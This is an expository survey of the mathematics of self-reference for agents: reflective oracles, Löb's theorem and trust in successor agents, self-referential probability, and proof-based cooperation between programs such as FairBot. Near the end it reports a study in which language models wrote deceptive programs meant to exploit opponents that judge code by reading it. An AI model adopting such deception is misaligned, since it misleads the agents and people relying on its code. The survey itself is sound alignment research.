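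Once the search is on its final branch, the answers at stage k are within 2⁻ᵏ of their limits, because later changes add up to at most 2^−(k+1) + 2^−(k+2) + … = 2⁻ᵏ. But nobody can tell whether the current branch is the final one, so the fineness of the grid does not bound the error. A partial oracle that has passed every test so far is "almost" reflective in the earlier sense, but it may not be "near" any reflective oracle, and the search may later abandon it.

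No program can calculate, for every question, how long the search must run to get within 1/3 of the right answer. If one could, the oracle would be computable to within 1/3, which T rules out. A user can stop the search at any time and read off an answer, but has no general way to know how accurate it is.

### Learning to predict other learners

Reflective oracles also solve a problem about learning, called the grain of truth problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in an infinitely repeated game who choose best replies to their beliefs and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

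A small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains players who cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about such players is also in the class. But Leike and colleagues point out that this is no longer true if tit for tat is added. Their solution is the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with one fixed reflective oracle. It contains every computable strategy, and it contains the best replies because a program can use the oracle to compare its options.

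If the players already know each other's strategies, the class contains an exact Nash equilibrium for any computable game, in which every player's strategy is a best reply even after moves that nobody makes. The results about learning are weaker. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if Bayesian players know the repeated game but not each other's strategies, then for any ε above zero they almost surely play, from some time on, much as they would in an ε-equilibrium.

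Bayesian players may never reach an approximate equilibrium if they don't know the game either. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always picks heads and wins only a third of the time. Neither changes strategy because each is nearly certain that doing so would mean getting nothing forever.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs, follows the best strategy under that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If everyone does this, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best reply converges to 1 for every positive ε. The players may still not learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, and the theorem gives no bound on how long the learning takes.

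*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives an explicit bound for prediction alone. The bound applies to a predictor that does at least as well as a weighted mixture of all hypotheses computable with the oracle. If a hypothesis takes K bits to describe, the predictor's total log loss never exceeds that hypothesis's by more than K bits. For a 1,000-bit hypothesis, the average excess over a million predictions is at most 0.001 bits per prediction. The bound limits how many observations the predictor needs, but not how long each prediction takes to calculate.

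The learning theorems also depend on exact ties. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution change the payoffs, such ties almost never occur and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. That is a valid defence of the theorem, but exact ties are unlikely with real payoffs. A smoothed oracle would let players randomise at near-ties as well, but the learning theorems assume an exact oracle.

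They also assume that all players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues themselves find this hard to justify for people, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Questions about short-running programs

An oracle becomes computable if it has to answer only about programs that finish quickly. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why it isn't enough to attach a number n to each question and require correct answers about programs that finish within, say, n² steps. Writing down a number takes far fewer steps than counting up to it, so a program can ask the oracle about a copy of itself with an exponentially larger n. That copy can do the same, and eventually some copy has enough time to run any given program that halts.

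The solution is to require every later question in the chain to fit within the limits set by the first. Only finitely many questions are then short enough to matter, and a program can find consistent answers to all of them, much as it would look for an equilibrium of a finite game. The post only sketches the existence proof. One commenter thought the proof would work but noted that it wasn't yet rigorous.

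The oracle still requires a great deal of computation. There are more than 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, and any of them might encode a question. The post also argues that the oracle can perform nondeterministic search, in which a program succeeds if any of its possible guesses is right. The program guesses at random and queries the oracle about whether its chance of success is above some tiny threshold. If only one 100-bit guess is right, that chance is about one in 10³⁰, so this method would fail with a margin of 0.01.

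But a margin wouldn't make the oracle much weaker. By another argument in the post, a program can do a few steps of a long calculation and then ask the oracle about a copy that continues from there, so the calculation is limited by memory instead of running time. Each copy's output is certain, so a margin below 1/2 doesn't affect the answers. A program with modest memory can also try all the guesses one after another, so it can still do the search that the margin seemed to prevent.

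### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions as well as their environment. The agents converge to ε-subjective embedded equilibria if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, which reflective oracles make possible for a class that includes all computable universes. In such an equilibrium, each agent is within ε of the best it can do according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can therefore cooperate, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate. Since ε measures only how far an agent falls short according to its own beliefs, letting ε go to zero doesn't lead back to a Nash equilibrium.

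In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), Wyeth aimed for a more direct approximate theorem, that an agent is almost optimal if it almost trusts itself to act as it really will. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. One of the post's examples, with numbers added, shows how serious this is. An agent on an island could swim to a better one. Staying is worth 0.9, arriving 1 and drowning 0. The agent would certainly swim if it jumped in, but it thinks there is a 15% chance that it would let itself sink. Jumping therefore seems worth only 0.85, so it stays.

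The agent can be 99.9999% sure, correctly, that it will stay. Its predictions of its actual behaviour can be as accurate as we like, and it still loses 0.1, because it never jumps and so never finds out that it would have swum.

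## Probabilities that describe themselves almost exactly

A program that queries an oracle about its own output and then does the opposite is a computer version of the liar paradox, in which a sentence is true exactly when it isn't. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski used such a sentence to prove that no language able to express arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences.

Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, but if we give every sentence a number, they can also be about sentences, including themselves. Suppose some formula of arithmetic picked out exactly the numbers of the true sentences. We could then construct a sentence L that is true if and only if the formula doesn't pick out L's own number. If L is true, the formula misses a true sentence, and if L is false, it picks out a false one. So no such formula exists.

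The standard responses are to define truth for each language only in a richer one, or to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains an extract from a 2013 draft in which Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász propose a third. Their language describes the probabilities an agent gives to the language's own sentences, and the agent may be wrong about these probabilities by less than any positive amount.

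### Why an agent can't trust its own proofs

The four were looking for an agent that could trust a successor. Suppose an agent takes a new action only if it can prove that the action is at least as good as a safe default. It is considering replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. To approve the replacement, it needs to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) that this requirement conflicts with Löb's theorem, even though the agent already acts on such proofs itself. By the theorem, a system can prove "if s is provable, then s" only if it already proves s.

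The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then s". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then s" is provable too. The system can also prove that L is provable, so it can prove s. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then s is provable". By assumption it also proves "if s is provable, then s". Together these give "if L is provable, then s", which is equivalent to L, so the system proves L. It can then prove that L is provable, and s follows.

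A system that trusts all its own proofs therefore proves everything, including that 0 = 1. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that it would also prove that the successor's default is the worst of all possible policies, so the successor could justify any action. If the agent instead uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, no contradiction arises as far as anyone knows, but the agent can't approve even an obviously safe successor.

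A stronger system can be used to justify trust in a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses ZFC and can't justify another. Starting at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would allow a million rewrites before the agent reached the same limit.

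Christiano and Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of systems, which Fallenstein describes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. System n consists of ordinary arithmetic and the axiom that if n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then system n + 1 is consistent. Each system can prove by calculation that its own n is not such a number, so each proves that the next is consistent. None can prove that this will work for every n, because that would require a proof that ZFC is consistent.

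For goals such as never destroying the world, a system's proofs that the goal will be met can be trusted if the system is consistent and the world is computable. If the world were going to end at some moment, a system containing arithmetic could prove this by calculating that far ahead, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that the world would never end. But a consistent system can prove, falsely, that something will happen one day, because no finite calculation refutes it.

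### Open boundaries

In Christiano and colleagues' proposal, an agent assigns a probability P(s) to each sentence s. These probabilities are coherent, and every theorem of some base theory, such as ZFC, has probability 1. The language includes a symbol for P, so the agent also assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities.

The agent cannot always know exactly what those probabilities are. Suppose it could, so that whenever a ≤ P(s) ≤ b for rational numbers a and b, the agent is certain of this. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P(G) is below 1. If P(G) were 0.9, the agent would be certain that P(G) is at most 0.9. It would then be certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. The same argument rules out every other value below 1. If P(G) were 1, we could set both a and b to 1, so the agent would be certain that P(G) is exactly 1. It would then be certain that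 G is false, which would make P(G) equal to 0, so P(G) has no possible value.

Christiano and colleagues require certainty only when P(s) lies strictly between a and b:

if a < P(s) < b, then P(a < P(s) < b) = 1.

P(G) still can't be below 1, because some rational number would lie between P(G) and 1, and the agent would be certain that P(G) is below that number. So P(G) is 1, which no longer leads to a contradiction, because any open interval that contains 1 also contains numbers slightly below it. The agent is certain that P(G) is above 0.999, above 0.999999, and so on. It is also certain of G, and therefore that P(G) is below 1. Any finite number of these beliefs can be true together, so they are consistent. The agent is certain that P(G) is below 1 by less than any positive amount, which is wrong because P(G) is exactly 1.

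*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, gives a similar example with a threshold of 30%. If a sentence is true exactly when its own probability is below 30%, the agent gives it a probability of exactly 30%. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that this probability is slightly below the threshold and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. One commenter compares the loss of precision to programming, where testing whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal is unreliable.

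### Why such probabilities exist

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the existence proof, which uses the same kind of fixed-point theorem as the one for reflective oracles. The proof maps each coherent assignment P to the set of assignments Q that describe P correctly, meaning that Q gives probability 1 to "a < P(s) < b" whenever this holds. The goal is to find a P that describes itself correctly. The theorem's most important condition here is that a limit of correct descriptions must correctly describe the limit of the assignments they describe.

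Open intervals satisfy this condition. Suppose P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and their descriptions Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q. If P(s) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(s) for all large enough n. Each of those Qₙ gives probability 1 to the statement that the probability of s lies strictly between a and b, so Q does too. This argument can fail for closed intervals. If Pₙ(s) is 0.5 + 1/n, the limit, 0.5, lies in the closed interval from 0.4 to 0.5, but no Pₙ(s) does, so Q need not give probability 1 to the statement that the probability of s lies in that interval.

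The proof gives no way to calculate P, and no program could calculate it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that this is true even for sentences that don't mention probability. Suppose a program could calculate coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic, with every theorem of Peano arithmetic at 1. We could go through the sentences in order and use the program to choose each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of our choices above zero. The result would be a computable, consistent theory that settles every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

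Mercier and colleagues can, at best, construct probabilities that are computable only in the limit, as some reflective oracles are. They consider this useless in practice and contrast it with large-sample statistics, where a scientist can use known rates of convergence to judge when to trust a finite sample. Their construction also doesn't include the reflection principle.

Getting around the liar paradox takes both open intervals and intermediate probabilities. The version with closed intervals also has intermediate probabilities and is still inconsistent. Open intervals would fail too if P could only be 0 or 1. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below 0.5. If that probability is 0, the agent is certain that it is below 0.5, so it should be 1. If it is 1, the agent is certain that it is above 0.5, so it should be 0. An open interval can separate 0 from 1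 perfectly, which leaves no room for a small error. The gain comes from giving up exact boundaries, which the continuous scale of probabilities makes possible.

### What the agent can't know about itself

The reflection principle doesn't fully work in reverse. If the agent is certain that P(s) lies strictly between a and b, P(s) may still equal a or b, as P(G) does. The agent also isn't always certain that it is certain. For example, it is certain of G but gives a probability of 0 to the claim that P(G) is 1.

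In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) study how far such limits extend. Typefree probabilities apply to all sentences, including those about probability. Their basic system keeps classical logic and the usual probability rules for finitely many events, and adds the rule that anything the system proves has probability 1.

They show that this system becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that an agent certain of something is also certain that it is certain. If P(G) were 1, the agent would be certain that P(G) is 1, and hence certain that G is false, which is a contradiction. So the system proves that P(G) is below 1, which is what G states. But since the system has now proved G, P(G) must be 1, which contradicts that result. The system stays consistent if we add the reverse axiom, that an agent certain of being certain of something is certain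 of it.

They also rule out the axiom that an agent who is less than certain of a sentence is certain that its probability for the sentence is below 1. Christiano and colleagues' agent satisfies this condition, because if P(s) is below 1, some open interval below 1 contains it, and the agent is certain that P(s) lies in that interval. This causes no contradiction as long as the agent isn't certain that it satisfies the condition. If it were, it could repeat the argument that P(G) must be 1, and would then be certain that G is false even though P(G) is 1.

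*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that an agent that satisfies the reflection principle can't give any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and that a corresponding principle, stated in its own language, holds. For open intervals, G is enough to show why. The claim implies that P(G) is 1 and hence that G is false. If the agent gave the claim a probability of one in a billion, it would have to give at least that much to G being false, but since P(G) = 1, the probability that G is false is 0.

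An infinitesimal error can also be expensive if the agent divides by it. Another comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an agent that can take $5 or a gamble that pays $10 unless a sentence H is true. H is true exactly when its probability is below 10%, so its probability is 10% and the gamble is worth $9. Suppose the agent judges each option by its expected payoff given that it takes that option. If it never gambles, it is certain only that its probability of gambling is below every positive number. The probability of H given that it gambles may then be a ratio of two infinitesimals, which the reflection principle doesn't restrict. If the agent puts this ratio above 1/2, the gamble seems worth less than $5, so the agent takes the $5, gives up $4 on average and, like the agent on the island, never finds out that it was wrong.

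### Leaving some probabilities open

Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth. Kripke assigned truth values in stages, starting with sentences that don't mention truth, and the liar sentence never receives one. Campbell-Moore does something similar with possible worlds, each of which has its own probabilities for the others. For some sentences, the construction determines only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

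Campbell-Moore also argues that introspection principles should use a truth predicate to connect sentences with claims about those sentences. An agent can then know its own probabilities wherever claims about them have a truth value, and the principles require nothing about sentences like G.

Christiano and colleagues object that theories with undefined sentences leave many ordinary statements undefined along with the paradoxical ones, and that the language has no way to express a test for which sentences are undefined. Undetermined probabilities also make decisions harder. An agent that knows only that a sentence's probability is between 0 and 1 has no basis for deciding whether to buy a 50-cent ticket on it. On the other hand, Christiano and colleagues' agent is certain of something false about G, and Campbell-Moore's agent isn't.

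### The button that nobody presses

The procrastination paradox tests whether an agent trusts its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice in the next round. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. The agent concludes that its goal will be met either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

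An agent that uses ZFC passes this test because it can't prove that its successors are reliable, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that a good solution to the problem of trust must not bring the paradox back. They report that Christiano and colleagues' logic fails the test in almost the same way as proof-based systems.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simpler version. Each agent in an endless line must press the button if the oracle gives a chance below 1 that a later agent will press it. Otherwise, the agent may wait. If the oracle gave a chance below 1 that agent 5 or a later agent would press, the chance for agent 6 onward would also be below 1. Agent 5 would then have to press, making the chance 1 and contradicting the oracle's answer. The oracle must therefore always give a chance of 1 that a later agent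 will press, so every agent may wait. If they all do, the oracle's answers are false, but it can still give them because each answer has to agree only with the answer for the next agent.

The agent's mistake about G has the same structure. The agent is certain that P(G) is less than 1, so if its base theory includes ordinary facts about real numbers, it is also certain that the gap is more than 1/n for some whole number n. Yet for every particular n, it is certain that the gap is less than 1/n. Gaifman's condition rules this out. It requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probabilities that one of the first n numbers has it. G shows that this condition is incompatible with the reflection principle. The condition also forces the agent to give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every falsehood 0, as Mercier and colleagues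 prove, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities.

A deadline removes the paradox, because the last agent has nobody left to rely on. Discounting can remove it too. Suppose that pressing now is worth 1 and each round of delay reduces the value by 1%. Waiting can then be worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses at once. It still does so if it overestimates the value of waiting by less than 0.01. If each round of delay reduces the value by only one part in a million, the error must be below one in a million, so the tolerance shrinks toward zero as the agent becomes more patient.

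Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting also helps agents that rely on proofs. If one plan's discounted reward is lower than another's, adding up the rewards for long enough will show this. The claim that a plan is at least as good as another can therefore be disproved in finite time if it is false, like the claim that the world never ends, and Fallenstein's infinite sequence of systems can handle it. But discounting changes the goal, because it makes a flourishing civilisation that dies out after a long enough time almost as good as one that lasts forever. One participant in the discussion of the oracle version asks whether any finite time would be long enough for that.

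### Trust without proof

Cieśliński and colleagues prove that their system can't consistently prove that everything it proves has probability 1. This is a weaker form of trust than the one Löb's theorem rules out, since a sentence with probability 1 may still be false. Lowering the required probability doesn't help. The system proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0. If it also proved that every provable sentence has a probability of at least 1%, it could prove that 0 = 1 isn't provable. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

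Dropping the requirement that an agent prove its successor reliable does help. An agent can be 99% sure that its proof system never proves anything false, and act on that. If all its successors use the same system, they share the same 1% doubt, so it doesn't grow over a million rewrites. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

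Relying on a successor's probabilities is harder than relying on its proofs. An agent that obeys Christiano and colleagues' principle can be 99% sure of its proof system, but it can't assign even a one-in-a-billion probability to the claim that a successor with the same probabilities is coherent and also obeys the principle. Logical inductors avoid this conflict because their knowledge of their own probabilities is never exact, but their self-trust is guaranteed only in the long run.

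## Cooperation by proof when proofs must be short

Löb's theorem stops an agent from trusting its own proofs, but it also lets two programs cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing a move. As before, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, but a lone defector now gets 4 instead of 5. Defecting no longer always gives a higher payoff, because a player's choice of program can change what the other program does.

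The simplest program that takes advantage of this cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 each, and a player who switches to anything else gets at most 1. But adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot that responds to what the other program does instead of how it is written. FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

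Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B", and both programs find the proof. The argument doesn't depend on the programs' exact code, so they can use different programming languages, and even different axioms if these have enough in common.

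### A limit on the length of proofs

As defined so far, FairBot would search forever when no proof exists. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but not that it is short, so Critch needed a version that keeps track of proof length.

Let □ₖp mean that p has a proof of at most k characters. Critch assumes that the proof system can describe any computable function, allows abbreviations, and can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. Critch also assumes that there is a computable function E such that, if p has a proof of k characters, the system can prove that fact in at most E(k) characters.

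Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. By Critch's theorem, there is then a number K such that the system proves p(k) for all k above K.

For FairBot, f(k) is k, and p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. If p(k) had a proof of at most k characters, both would find it and cooperate, so the theorem applies, and two FairBots cooperate whenever their limit is large enough. One general proof of fixed length covers every k above K, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as it takes to write k. A limit of a billion characters has only 30 binary digits, so as k grows, the limit soon exceeds the length of the proof. Critch extends the result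 to pairs of different programs with different limits, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof and both limits are large enough.

### All or nothing

If the limit is too low, neither FairBot finds a proof and both defect. Even if the limit is only one character short of the shortest proof, each player earns 1 instead of 3, the same as with no search at all. Raising only one program's limit doesn't help. The program whose limit is still too low defects, so the claim that it cooperates is false. The other program can't prove a false claim however long it searches, so it defects too.

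FairBot's protection against exploitation holds at every limit on proof length because it depends only on the proof system being sound, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. A limit that is too low can make FairBot miss the benefits of cooperation, but it can't make FairBot cooperate with a defector.

None of these works estimates where the threshold for cooperation lies. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, list calculating the necessary proof lengths as an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that thresholds exist but do not compute them. Critch and colleagues say only that ten characters are too few, and a billion should be plenty, for a proof of the much easier claim that a program which always defects will defect.

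The known bounds allow the threshold to be extremely high. Critch expected E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical systems. Duclaux and colleagues fully specified a proof system and proved, with every step checked by the proof assistant Lean, that a polynomial of degree 16 bounds E(k). That still satisfies the theorem, but the guarantee may begin only when k is very large. Ignoring all constants, k permanently overtakes (log₂ k)¹⁶ only at about 3 × 10³². The polynomial is an upper bound on the length of proofs about proofs, so the real threshold may be far lower.

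A search with a high limit on proof length can still be quick. Checking every string in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, but the theorem allows any order. Critch and colleagues note that if the programs try the right proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second.

Searching for longer proofs can also prevent cooperation. Critch and colleagues describe a variant of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies cooperate when the limit on proof length is very low, because neither finds such a proof. When the limit is high enough, by the bounded theorem, they find a proof that both will defect, so they do.

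If FairBot plays its mirror image and both have the same limit on proof length, FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates, whatever the limit. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. The swap turns each program into the other and each proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot can't be the one that cooperates, because its opponent would then exploit it.

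### Proving that a search will fail

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. If the other program is FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's proof search would fail. A system that could prove this would prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot use a stronger system for this check, which adds the axiom that the first system is consistent.

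They expected their theorems to hold for programs with limited proof searches too, given the right parameters. But Duclaux and colleagues' bounded PrudentBot uses the same proof system and the same length limit for both of its checks. It therefore needs a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters will fail. Whether a proof that short exists depends on an open question about the length of consistency proofs. If one exists, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy when k is large. If none exists, all of them defect. The same question leaves nine of the 78 pairings among twelve programs undecided.

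### Simulation with a small chance of trust

A program could instead run the other program and copy its choice, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), by Caspar Oesterheld, proposes the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two of them meet, the chain of simulations continues until one program in it cooperates outright. Every earlier program in the chain copies that choice, so both players' programs cooperate with probability 1 for any ε above zero. If ε is zero, neither ever makes a choice.

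Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so a chain has 1/ε runs on average, or 100 if ε is 1%. A program that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε, or 1.03 for the same ε. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that with these payoffs cooperation is an equilibrium for any positive ε up to 2/3, where defecting would earn 3 on average, the same as cooperating. Halving ε halves the defector's extra payoff of 3ε but doubles the average number of runs.

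Unlike FairBot, these programs cooperate gradually less often as computing time gets shorter. Suppose a referee stops each program after n runs and counts that as defection. If ε is 1%, each program cooperates with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten runs, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. With ten runs, each player earns 1.19 on average, while two FairBots with too low a limit earn 1. Players can also choose a higher ε when the limit on runs is low. With ε at 40%, each program cooperates 99.4% of the time with only ten runs, but a program that always defects would then earn 2.2.

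*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the method works less well with more players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others and ε is 1%, each run starts nearly two more on average. The number of runs then usually grows without limit, so a program has about a 99% chance of never finishing.

Oesterheld also shows that ε-grounded FairBots cooperate with the original, proof-based FairBots. But PrudentBot defects against them, no matter how small ε is, because it requires a proof that the other program defects against a constant defector, and an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with that defector with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only a proof that the other program defects against the constant defector with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, but PrudentBot always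 defects if θ is any higher.

### Payor's lemma

In 2023, Critch drew attention to another route to cooperation by proof, called Payor's lemma. Löb's theorem requires the system to prove □x → x, meaning that if x is provable, it is true. Payor's lemma instead requires a proof of □(□x → x) → x. In both cases, the conclusion is that the system proves x. The proof of Payor's lemma takes six steps:

1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
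2. □x → □(□x → x), because any proof of x can be extended using step 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because the system has now proved step 4.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

Unlike the usual proof of Löb's theorem, this proof doesn't need a sentence that refers to its own provability. It also doesn't need the system to prove that whatever is provable is provably provable, the requirement that led Duclaux and colleagues to their polynomial of degree 16.

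To apply the lemma to a group, let x be the statement that everyone cooperates. Each program cooperates if it can prove that a proof of x would imply x. If every program follows this rule, the proof system can prove the lemma's assumption, so all the programs cooperate.

### From proofs to probabilities

One way to bring in probability is to make only the programs' actions uncertain. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with probability at least q. If the search limit is high enough, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% when q is 99%. This guarantee weakens smoothly as q falls, but the programs still need a complete proof, so the threshold in k remains.

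A more radical change is to replace "x is provable" with "x has a probability above p". The proof of Löb's theorem then fails because it combines beliefs. If an agent is more than 90% sure of x and more than 90% sure that x implies y, it may be only slightly more than 80% sure of y. Payor's lemma avoids this loss because step 2 of its proof uses an implication that the system has already proved, and if x provably implies y, then y is at least as probable as x.

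Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, proves the probabilistic version of Payor's lemma from two axioms. If the system proves x, it also proves that x has probability 1, and if it proves that x implies y, it also proves that y is at least as probable as x. These axioms are consistent, since every sentence could have probability 1, but such probabilities would be useless. Demski suggests ruling them out by adding two ordinary rules of probability, but leaves open whether all four axioms together are consistent. They seem to be, since they all follow from the rules of the typefree system of Cieśliński and colleagues, which is consistent.

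Kumar tried to prove the lemma in Christiano and colleagues' logic, which satisfies the reflection principle, in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023). The argument assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. A commenter pointed out that this is false there, because the sentence G has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note that the post's framing was somewhat confused and shouldn't be taken literally, but stood by some of its core intuitions.

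Kumar also considers a group whose members need different levels of confidence before they cooperate. Another comment on the post covers members who cooperate only with some probability even when they are confident enough. If three such agents would each cooperate with a probability above 90%, the lemma gives a probability above 70% that all three do, and above 97% if each would cooperate with a probability above 99%. But these are the probabilities that the agents' own theory assigns to cooperation, so they predict the agents' behaviour only if they are accurate.

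Demski conjectures that some version of Payor's lemma holds for many theories of self-referential probability. Demski's *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (November 2025) argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because, once probabilities replace proofs, an agent's belief in its own reliability no longer implies belief in the outcome. An agent can be confident that its estimate of x is accurate while giving x a low probability. Demski hopes to turn Payor's lemma into a general decision method that doesn't need a definition of cooperation in advance, but has not yet found a probabilistic form of it.

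### Programs that are only partly readable

In all these results, each program can read the other's code in full. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption in simulations with eight fixed programs, each of which receives only a signal about which program it faces. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes. A program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency.

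When programs required a probability of 80%, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 47%, but at 48% every simulated population reached full cooperation. When they required certainty, only full transparency was enough. These jumps may partly occur because the programs themselves switch from defection to cooperation at a fixed level of confidence.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a limit on partial transparency. If players can always change what their programs do without changing the information the other program receives, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

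In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which players can see each other's source code, in pairs and in evolving populations. Cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies all emerged, and the models adapted their programs over repeated games. A deceptive program that defects can't trick a FairBot with a sound proof system into cooperating, but it might trick a model that judges code by reading it.

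## What an agent's competence implies about its model of the world

If an agent is good at enough different tasks, an observer who can't read its code can still learn how its environment works by watching its choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind that allows for error from the start. It assumes only that the agent doesn't fail too often. The agent doesn't need to have coherent probabilities or a utility function, or to be optimal at anything.

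The agent's environment has finitely many states, and each action moves the agent to a new state with some fixed probability. A model of the world is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

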